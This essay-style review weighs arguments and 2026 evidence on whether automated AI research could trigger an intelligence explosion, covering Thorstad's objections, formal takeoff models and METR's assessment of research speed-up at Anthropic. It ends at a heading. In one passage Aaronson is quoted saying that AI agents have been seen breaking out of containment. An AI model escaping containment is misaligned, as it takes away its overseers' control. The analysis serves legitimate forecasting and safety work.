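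Thorstad recognises this distinction. In a note, he says that falling research productivity is compatible with AI agents being more intelligent, learning faster and remembering more than people, because productivity measures what a fixed amount of research achieves. He also accepts that AI would be good at mastering an ever larger body of knowledge, a task that slows human researchers down. But he insists that fishing-out is a feature of problems, not of the agents who work on them, and that even a small decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles.

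However, both the difficulty of research and the gains from it compound. If research got harder at the rate it has for chips, the fiftieth doubling after the first would take more than 800 times as much work as the first, but by then the technology would be about a quadrillion times as good. Whether research effort kept up would depend on how much of that gain made the researchers more productive. Progress would be much harder to sustain in a field like drug research, where it would take over forty times the spending just to keep approvals constant.

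How hard a problem is depends partly on the method used to attack it. A problem that one method never solves may be easy to solve with another.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Famous open problems in mathematics are a rough test of this, because generations of talented people failed to solve them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) lists the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of them in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the record for a single year was four. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem.

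Some of these results came from new ideas, not just longer searches. One old problem asks how many colours it takes to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with an arrangement of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model has since ruled out five (Gasarch 2026, *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*). It showed that any such colouring with five colours would imply another with more regular properties, and then that the second kind can't exist. Gasarch writes that he had assumed the model found a larger arrangement of points.

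The results were also cheap. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and in October it published solutions or partial progress on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the running cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total is about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The higher figure is around a month's salary for a mathematician, but it leaves out the cost of training the model.

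Rising difficulty didn't prevent a huge jump in output. But a new kind of researcher could cause such a jump once, after which productivity might start falling again. The list of 100 problems is too short to show whether this will happen. At the same pace, the remaining 68 would last only about 13 months, so the rate will have to fall soon even if the AI systems keep getting better.

Mathematicians can write new problems, but Tao (2026) warns that people are using up the good ones in a "non-renewable" way. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, for example, but the answer would teach us nothing. He compares the shortage of good problems to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. His worry is a version of Thorstad's pond analogy, except that AI is now depleting the supply.

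A count of solved problems also gives a sharply defined question the same weight as a broad research programme. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, calls OpenAI's release a watershed, but adds that it made barely any progress on the general problems of the Langlands program, a vast set of conjectures that connect number theory with other parts of mathematics. Outside mathematics, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which predates the October release, similarly reports faster discovery of software security flaws, but generally less acceleration for the more severe ones.

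The results don't directly test self-improvement either, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't make the next model better at AI research. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the results in the October release, although he expects that people who understood the ideas would find some. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) tells a story, which he stresses is not a prediction, in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI has become robustly superhuman at mathematics.

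### Bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for planning and analysis and one for running an experiment. An AI that did its nine weeks of work instantly would still have to wait a week for the result, so the project would go only ten times as fast. Thorstad takes this argument from Aghion and colleagues and applies it to the components of an algorithm. In general, if a share f of the original time becomes s times as fast:

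overall speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a tenth of the work isn't sped up, doing the rest 100 times as fast instead of 10 times as fast less than doubles the overall speed. Thorstad lists steps that would be hard to speed up, including mining materials, building factories and generating power, and concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion.

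A fixed bottleneck stops the acceleration but leaves the process running at its new speed, which is ten times the old one in this example.

The example also assumes that the slow tenth stays the same size. If the AI used its spare time to plan so carefully that it needed only half as much experimental work, the limit would rise from 10 to 20. It could also replace some experiments with simulations, or test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one. These are forms of substitution, in which a plentiful input partly replaces a scarce one.

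Whether output has a limit depends on how far labour can substitute for computing power. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra labour is useless once computing power runs short. If output is instead proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power, a hundredfold increase in labour alone gives ten times the output, and a ten-thousandfold increase gives a hundred times. Output can then grow without a cap, although each tenfold gain takes far more labour than the last.

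AI researchers could also run experiments in parallel. A laboratory that runs ten week-long experiments at once gets ten results a week. However, this requires ten times the equipment, and it doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues identify several inputs that could become bottlenecks in AI research. People might still have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. There might not be enough computing power to train models, run AI researchers or carry out their experiments. Good data could run out too, although the paper cites evidence that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data. If any of these inputs becomes scarce and nothing can replace it, the feedback weakens, so an acceleration that sustains itself for a while could still stop.

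They also describe a way out, in which more capable AI raises economic output and the extra money pays for more computing power and data. This relieves a shortage of money faster than a shortage of chips, because factories and power stations take time to build, so an explosion that depended on this wider loop would go at the pace of construction.

Mathematics has unusually few bottlenecks of this kind, which may be why progress there was so fast. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it if it is written in a suitable formal language. But even in mathematics, people need time to absorb the results. Calegari calls the OpenAI papers "atrociously written". Aaronson wants to keep human understanding central, and notes that the alternative is to let AI models understand and apply the results as well, which would remove this bottleneck.

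### The distance to the ceiling

There are physical limits to how far chips can improve. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually.

But a ceiling is no objection if it is high enough, as Ord argues, so what matters is the distance to it. A simple way to add a ceiling M to the growth equation is:

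dI/dt = kI^p(1 − I/M)

With p = 1.5, the percentage growth rate rises until intelligence reaches a third of the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, the rate rises until intelligence has increased more than 300-fold. If the ceiling is only three times the starting level, the rate falls from the start.

Transistors are close to their minimum size. Shrinking them to the width of one atom would make a flat chip about 100 times as dense, which is fewer than seven doublings, or 13 years at the traditional pace. Designers could still stack layers of transistors, specialise chips for AI or use more chips. Thorstad allows that new methods may get around some physical constraints, but he expects growth to slow while people look for them. Such a slowdown is plausible for any single technology, but it is harder to derive a limit on intelligence from it, because an abstract account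 of an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on smaller transistors.

### Algorithms that seemed impossible to improve

Software could have a ceiling too. Thorstad notes that people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a very long time, and that if these are already close to the best achievable performance, little is left to gain, though he doesn't claim to know that they are. Algorithms for training neural networks evidently weren't close to that limit in 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have since cut the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700.

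Theoretical computer science offers a more direct test of how well people can recognise such a ceiling. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two of n points in a network, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight savings that left the exponents unchanged, and many researchers had come to believe that no method could lower them.

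In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered the algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. It uses known ways of turning both problems into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, where only a few entries of the result are needed. It modifies a 1982 multiplication method to skip the steps that matter only to unwanted entries. The researchers had previously tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas and failed.

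The practical gain is negligible. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps. Halving the steps would take a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. These figures also ignore the fixed overhead, which the paper describes as enormous. The authors think the exponents can probably be improved, and they left out slightly better versions because those were much more complicated.

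The result is more informative about how researchers judge ceilings. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a passage from two years earlier on why people believed these problems had no faster solution. The main reason was that many had looked for one and failed. Mathematicians had also proved that some restricted kinds of algorithm couldn't do better, but the new algorithm isn't one of those kinds.

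Another October result was a larger advance, at least in theory. 3SAT asks whether a set of simple logical conditions on n variables can all be true at once, and researchers widely believed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with n. OpenAI found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The same blog post suggests new lower bounds on running time to believe in, such as an exponent of 1.5 for 3SUM, "at least until AI gives" a faster algorithm.

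The 3SUM example weakens the inference that a method is near its ceiling because people have worked on it for a long time. It doesn't show that the algorithms used in AI have a lot of room left to improve. 3SUM is not a model of intelligence, and a method can be far from a theoretical optimum and still be hard to improve in practice.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad also argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence because it is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before we look at the evidence for it. He thinks we should give it little credence until its supporters provide strong evidence, and that it isn't enough to show that an explosion is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it.

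This is reasonable for the version he attacks, in which exponential or hyperbolic growth continues until machines surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. If harder discoveries, bottlenecks and ceilings each have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping the process before that point, the chance of reaching it is 12.5 percent. Making a decade of progress in one year requires much less, so it should start with a higher probability.

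Long exponential growth is not extraordinary in itself. Thorstad's own figures have the number of transistors on a chip growing 33 million-fold in fifty years. Hyperbolic growth has a precedent too, but not an encouraging one. In their 1960 model of world population, von Foerster and colleagues fitted this formula to estimates of the population N going back about two thousand years:

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

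Here t is the date in years. The growth exponent is about 2, as in Solomonoff's model, and the population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The date passed with a little over eight billion people alive. The case is useful because the formula did so well at first. In 1975, fifteen years after von Foerster published it, the population was larger than the formula predicted, so comparing the two would have shown no sign of a slowdown. Growth then fell behind mainly because people chose to have fewer children, which the equation doesn't represent. An intelligence explosion could likewise fit its equation closely until something outside the equation changed.

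The evidence has also changed since Thorstad's paper appeared in 2024. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, many of his colleagues would have said it was implausible that a self-improving superintelligence would take over without warning. They would have said that people would first see AI agents breaking out of containment and solving major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he has no patience with sceptics who respond by choosing a new sign to wait for.

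Anyone who named those signs should now take an explosion more seriously. How much more depends on how much likelier the signs are if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. If they are five times as likely, someone who had put the chance of an explosion at 1 percent should raise it to just under 5 percent, and someone who had put it at 10 percent should raise it to 36 percent. The true ratio is probably lower than five, because very capable AI could do these things without any feedback loop.

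So the burden of proof remains on those who predict a sustained explosion, though it is lighter than it was in 2024. Thorstad goes further and says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. That claim would need good evidence that the difficulty of discoveries will grow faster than the effort AI adds, or that some bottleneck or ceiling will stop the process early. A long record of slow human progress is not enough, since researchers had the same kind of evidence about 3SUM.

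## How formal takeoff models differ from the abstract accounts

A formal takeoff model is a mathematical model of accelerating AI progress that specifies the inputs to research, such as researchers and computing power, and how they combine. It separates how fast AI adds research effort from how fast discoveries get harder, which most of the abstract accounts do not do. Most of these models derive from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth, when all researchers were human.

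### From human researchers to automated ones

In Jones's model, new ideas come from researchers who build on existing ideas. Ord writes it as:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, above 0, represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β, which falls as technology improves unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

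Growth stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. During a period of steady growth, two growth rates are therefore enough to estimate the return to research:

λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

Based on figures from Bloom and colleagues, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, a return of about five doublings of density per doubling of effort.

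Better technology can create more AI researchers, though it doesn't directly create more human ones. Suppose the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run is its computing power K times its software efficiency A. Replacing L with KA and holding K fixed makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same mechanism as a workforce that produces better AI systems, which expand the workforce further.

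Ord says that Solomonoff and Moravec had already made this substitution for hardware. He also points out that such a model describes an explosion in the amount of labour, not in intelligence. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so when that would yield more. But the result is a lower bound only if extra copies are as useful as the model assumes. If no number of mediocre researchers can find what one excellent researcher would, counting them all as labour overstates the feedback.

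### Research as a set of tasks

Replacing L with KA assumes that AI does all the research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones 2018, first circulated in 2017) considers the period before that, dividing research into many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. It assumes that more of one task can't easily make up for less of another.

If automation stops at 90 percent of the tasks, progress gets a one-off boost and then returns to its old long-run rate. But if machines take over half of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed staff of 1,000 people has half as many tasks to work on each year, so the number of people per task doubles. Technology can then keep growing exponentially without more researchers. If machines eventually do everything, and existing ideas make new ones even slightly easier to find, Aghion and colleagues show that output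 becomes infinite in finite time. They conclude more generally that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Tom Davidson turned this approach into a model of AI takeoff in 2023. Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the 2023 model covers partial automation, hardware research and rising spending on computing power. Their own model covers only software, but they examine more closely how large the first speed-up would be and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

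The software-only question comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who hold hardware fixed and ask whether better software would be enough for an explosion. They did this because sceptics had often argued that an explosion would have to wait for better chips. They argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress would keep accelerating after that jump in the number of researchers depends on the return to research.

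To estimate the return, they looked at how fast AI software had improved. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months, although cheaper hardware and lower profit margins contributed to this. They settled on about six months for both. If research effort had doubled every year, for example, the return would be 2. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put the return above 1.

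Eth and Davidson considered two obstacles, the fixed computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. They argued that more efficient algorithms reduce the computation needed for both experiments and training, so both could keep getting faster. But much of this saving disappears if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

### The loop through capability

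In Cunningham and colleagues' baseline model, higher algorithmic efficiency (A) raises AI capability (C), and more capable AI finds further algorithmic improvements faster.

They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Suppose efficiency rises by 1 percent. With invented values, the effect on the speed of discovery, dA/dt, is:

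- Existing algorithms help researchers find new ones, which raises dA/dt by 0.3 percent even if capability stays the same. This is the direct feedback.
- Capability rises by 1 percent, and each 1 percent of capability raises dA/dt by 0.6 percent. This adds 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 percent.

In total, dA/dt rises by 0.9 percent. But the percentage growth rate is dA/dt divided by A, and A has risen by 1 percent, so the growth rate falls by about 0.1 percent. Progress fades. If each 1 percent of capability raised dA/dt by 0.8 percent instead, the total would be 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1, and the growth rate would rise by about 0.1 percent. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore:

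direct feedback + (response of capability to efficiency × response of discovery to capability) > 1

If the elasticities are constant, the left side is the growth exponent p for algorithmic efficiency. The table is based on an assumed initial growth rate that would double efficiency every year.

| Total elasticity | First doubling | Ten doublings | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
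| 0.9 | 12.4 months | 14.4 years | Half the original |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 11.6 months | 7.2 years | Twice the original |

The time to the first doubling of efficiency differs by less than a month between the top and bottom rows. But by the time efficiency has doubled ten times in the top row, it has become infinite in the bottom row.

Eth and Davidson's test is a special case of this condition. If AI labour rises in proportion to efficiency, λ corresponds to the loop and 1 − β to the direct feedback. The accelerating example then has λ = 0.8 and β = 0.7, for a return to research of 1.14.

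### Why acceleration can be temporary

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a shortage of people, data or computing power does not change the condition for acceleration, but it can lower the elasticities as AI improves.

The earlier formula for bottlenecks shows how this happens. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work and gets faster in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A, while the other 20 percent consists of experiments that always take the same time. If A starts at 1, the speed of research is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/A). At first, making the AI 1 percent faster speeds up research by 0.8 percent. With a direct feedback of 0.3, the total elasticity is 1.1, as in the accelerating example. But as the AI gets faster, its share of the work takes up less of the total time, so speeding it up further helps less.

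| Algorithmic efficiency | Speed of research | Total elasticity | Growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The acceleration ends before efficiency has doubled, and the growth rate never rises more than 3 percent above its starting level. A measurement at the start would have correctly shown self-sustaining acceleration but would have been a very poor guide to later growth.

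Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of episode a "growth spurt". They expect spurts because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. If two processes each use half of training's computation and AI improves only one, training can at most double in efficiency. Some parts also have little room to improve. A program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's computing power can only double its efficiency. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making an existing model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network. A spurt could restart if AI learned to improve whichever part was limiting further progress, so a series of spurts might look like one long acceleration.

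Better algorithms may also be of no use without more training compute. As an extreme example, Cunningham and colleagues set capability equal to T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 1 to 100 makes the AI a hundred times as capable, but raising A further has no effect unless T also rises. Cunningham and colleagues constructed this example because Hans Gundlach and colleagues had found that algorithmic progress was faster for large training runs than for small ones.

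Another possible explanation for this evidence is that developers looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If computing power stopped growing, developers or the AI doing their research would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs. Past progress may therefore understate what research on fixed hardware could achieve.

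### Can thinking replace experiments?

The table of research speeds assumes that extra thinking can't replace any experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether it can. Their key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily research can use more of one input and less of another.

Each case has its own condition. For example, the direct feedback might be 0.3, and a 1 percent increase in total research effort might speed up discovery by 0.8 percent.

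- If σ is above 1, AI labour can eventually supply nearly all the effort, so the total is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and growth explodes.
- If σ equals 1 and labour accounts for half of the effort, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 and growth fades.
- If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, leaving only 0.3.

When σ is below 1, an explosion requires the direct feedback alone to exceed 1. If it did, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

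They estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that could easily replace labour with it should have bought a lot more of it per employee. The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold of 1.

But the largest models grew at the same time. If an experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model to be informative, cheaper computing power doesn't necessarily make experiments cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing a company's raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of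 zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the estimate for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong because the assumption practically fixes the number of experiments. Whitfill and Wu also used headcounts that include staff who do no research, and filled in some wages from job postings and similar sources.

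Much depends on how well small experiments predict how large models behave. If a laboratory can always learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size of its best model, it can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size, but the condition for an explosion stays the same. That condition would be easier to meet if AI researchers got steadily better at extrapolating from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model leaves out this possibility.

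Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Revenue and investment

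Over a longer period, revenue from AI can pay for more computing power and data, which adds an economic loop to the technological one.

In the fading example, the direct feedback was 0.3 and the loop through capability was 0.6. To add the economic loop, Cunningham and colleagues first divide the loop through capability by one minus the direct feedback, which gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. Progress fades because this is below 1. Now suppose that a 1 percent gain in capability raises revenue by 0.2 percent, that investment in training compute rises in proportion to revenue, and that 1 percent more training compute raises capability by 1 percent. The economic loop then contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Adding this to 0.86 gives 1.06, so progress accelerates, even though it would fade with either loop alone.

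This economic loop doesn't involve better algorithms. Revenue can also pay for data, more AI researchers and the experiments they need. Funding those experiments could relieve the bottleneck that ended the growth spurt.

In the model, "revenue" can mean either the output of the whole economy or the income of one company. Buying more chips raises their price substantially when all companies do it, but not when only one does. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI laboratories depend mostly on outside investment rather than revenue. Investors can pay for computing power years before it earns anything, so this loop could move faster than sales alone would allow. It could also break if investors lost confidence while AI was still improving.

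*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) provides the general theory behind this combination of loops. It models several research sectors, such as software and hardware, that make each other more productive. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either of two sectors speeds up its own progress by 0.7 percent and the other's by 0.4 percent. Neither would accelerate if the other stood still, but if both improve by 1 percent, each speeds up by 1.1 percent, so they accelerate together.

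In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this result if automation spread to new tasks fast enough. The six-year figure therefore depends on the assumed schedule of automation, and a slower schedule could give a very different date.

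### Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient

These conditions can hold without AI doing all the research, and full automation doesn't guarantee them. In the fading example, the growth rate would eventually fall even if AI did every research task, but full automation could raise it sharply first. Suppose 100,000 AI researchers replace 1,000 people of equal ability. With λ = 0.6, research goes about 16 times as fast. If efficiency had been doubling once a year, the next ten doublings would take about 11 months, even with a total elasticity of only 0.9. The growth rate would return to its old level only after efficiency had improved about a trillionfold, and progress would probably hit a ceiling long before that. Growth that fades in the mathematical sense can therefore still produce most of what people fear from an explosion.

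Growth can also accelerate without full automation. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half of the tasks in both production and research, and existing ideas help moderately in finding new ones. Output still becomes infinite at a finite date if a 1 percent improvement in ideas raises output by more than 0.5 percent. The example assumes that machines' work can partly substitute for people's (σ = 1). If σ is below 1, the tasks that only people can do will eventually limit growth, unless AI keeps taking them over.

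*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks from people. In this model, better technology increases the research input that AI supplies per unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose this share is 10 percent. Running twice as many AI researchers does little for those tasks, but if more capable AI cuts the share to 5 percent, the same people can put twice as much work into each remaining task. When human tasks are the bottleneck, making AI more efficient is therefore a poor substitute for making it more capable. The model doesn't include experiments, so it can't show whether they would become the next bottleneck.

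For the economy as a whole, automating research may not be the most important step. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of AI that can do essentially all work, and concluded that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

### The abstract accounts in formal terms

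The abstract accounts contain many of the same quantities under other names, or leave them unstated.

| Account | Leaves open | Fixes by assumption | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | How each machine improves on the last | Design ability outpaces the growing difficulty of design | Experiments and computing power as separate inputs |
| Vinge | Which of his four routes succeeds | Faster simulation makes each generation arrive sooner | Any equation linking inputs to the speed of progress |
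| Solomonoff | How to build the first human-level machine | Hardware progress is proportional to the size of the research community, and spending is constant | Harder discoveries, slow factories and the economic loop |
| Chalmers | The method of improvement and the length of a generation | The percentage gain per generation doesn't shrink | Separate inputs, since shortages count as obstacles or defeaters |
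| Yudkowsky | The exact return on reinvested cognitive work | The return is high and comes quickly | Separate elasticities for labour, computing power and data |
| Bostrom | The unit of intelligence and the date of the crossover | An AI's contribution to research is proportional to its intelligence | The inputs that determine recalcitrance |

Solomonoff came closest to a formal takeoff model, ten years before Jones's paper. His equations correspond to λ = 1, which means researchers never duplicate each other's work, and β = 0, which means percentage gains never get harder. The exponent 1 + λ − β is then 2, as in his model once the community of machines is large.

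Bostrom's formula also resembles Jones's model with λ = 1, with optimization power in place of researchers. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1. In Bostrom's worked example, recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, so β = 0. The total elasticity is 1.5 when the system contributes as much as the people do, and it approaches 2 as the system takes over. Most of the explosion in the example therefore comes from assuming that percentage gains don't get harder as intelligence rises, an assumption that Jones built his model to avoid.

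Yudkowsky's multiplication factor k is easy to confuse with the total elasticity because both have a threshold of 1. If k is constant and above 1, cognitive work grows exponentially, which corresponds to a total elasticity of exactly 1 however large k is. Yudkowsky's fast explosion could therefore fail Cunningham and colleagues' test even if intelligence doubled every week.

Chalmers's proportionality thesis does not specify how long each generation of AI takes, so it does not imply a particular elasticity. If each generation brings the same percentage gain and takes the same time, the total elasticity is 1. If each generation takes less time than the last, it is higher. Vinge's account is the hardest to translate into a formal model. Aghion and colleagues classify his 1993 essay as a prediction of infinite growth in finite time, a reading he had already rejected in 1998.

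### What each kind of account is good for

Researchers can use a formal model to work out what to measure. For example, Cunningham and colleagues argue that elasticities can be estimated from a company's budget. A company that spends its research money well will keep moving it towards whichever input helps most per dollar. Once it has found the best mix, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If running AI researchers takes 10 percent of the research budget, 1 percent more AI labour should add about 0.1 percent to research effort. Companies could publish this share, but they don't.

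If several laboratories measured a total elasticity of 0.6 and found no sign that it was rising, a forecast of an imminent software explosion would be hard to defend. The same result would not refute Good's argument, which is also why that argument is much less useful for predicting the next five years. Good and Vinge did give dates, but they based these mostly on guesses about hardware, not on their arguments for an explosion.

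The abstract accounts cover routes nobody has thought of yet better than the formal models do. Good's reasoning applies to neural networks that write code for their own successors, although he couldn't have described the companies, chips or training methods involved. A model of today's software research doesn't cover improved human brains, and it could fail if AI moved to a very different method. Eth and Davidson partly addressed this limitation by looking at progress in algorithms of all kinds. For large problems, close to half of algorithm families had hardly improved in several decades, about a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about another quarter had doubled more than once a year. A new route could therefore improve much faster than the present one or hardly at all.

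Formal models also involve a trade-off between realism and prediction. A model with constant elasticities gives a definite date, but the growth spurt shows how misleading that date can be. If the elasticities can change, the model can describe bottlenecks and new methods, but today's measurements are then little help in predicting the distant future unless someone can also predict those changes. Most formal models also leave out the length of each improvement cycle, which Ord thinks AI companies should perhaps have to report.

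The formal models are the better guide to the next few years of AI, because the main routes are known and some of the inputs are measurable. Their least certain quantity is how research responds to more capable AI, which Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky also had to assume. Cunningham and colleagues think a randomised trial could measure it by giving researchers AI models of different capability and comparing how much they get done.

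## What the measurements of 2026 show

Two studies from autumn 2026 are relevant to how research responds to more capable AI, the least certain quantity in the formal models. In September, Cunningham and colleagues compared a rough estimate of this response with the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. In November, METR reported how much AI was speeding up research inside one company, Anthropic.

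### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

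The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. On this kind of index, a steeper straight line means faster exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency and training compute combined, while in an intelligence explosion the line would keep getting steeper.

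The interval comes from one way of analysing the scores, and other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

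METR also guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone raises the pace by a factor of about 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right, then, the speed-up came mostly from people working with AI.

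Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take both that finding and the 80 percent figure on trust.

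Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, though the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

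### Other explanations for the steeper line

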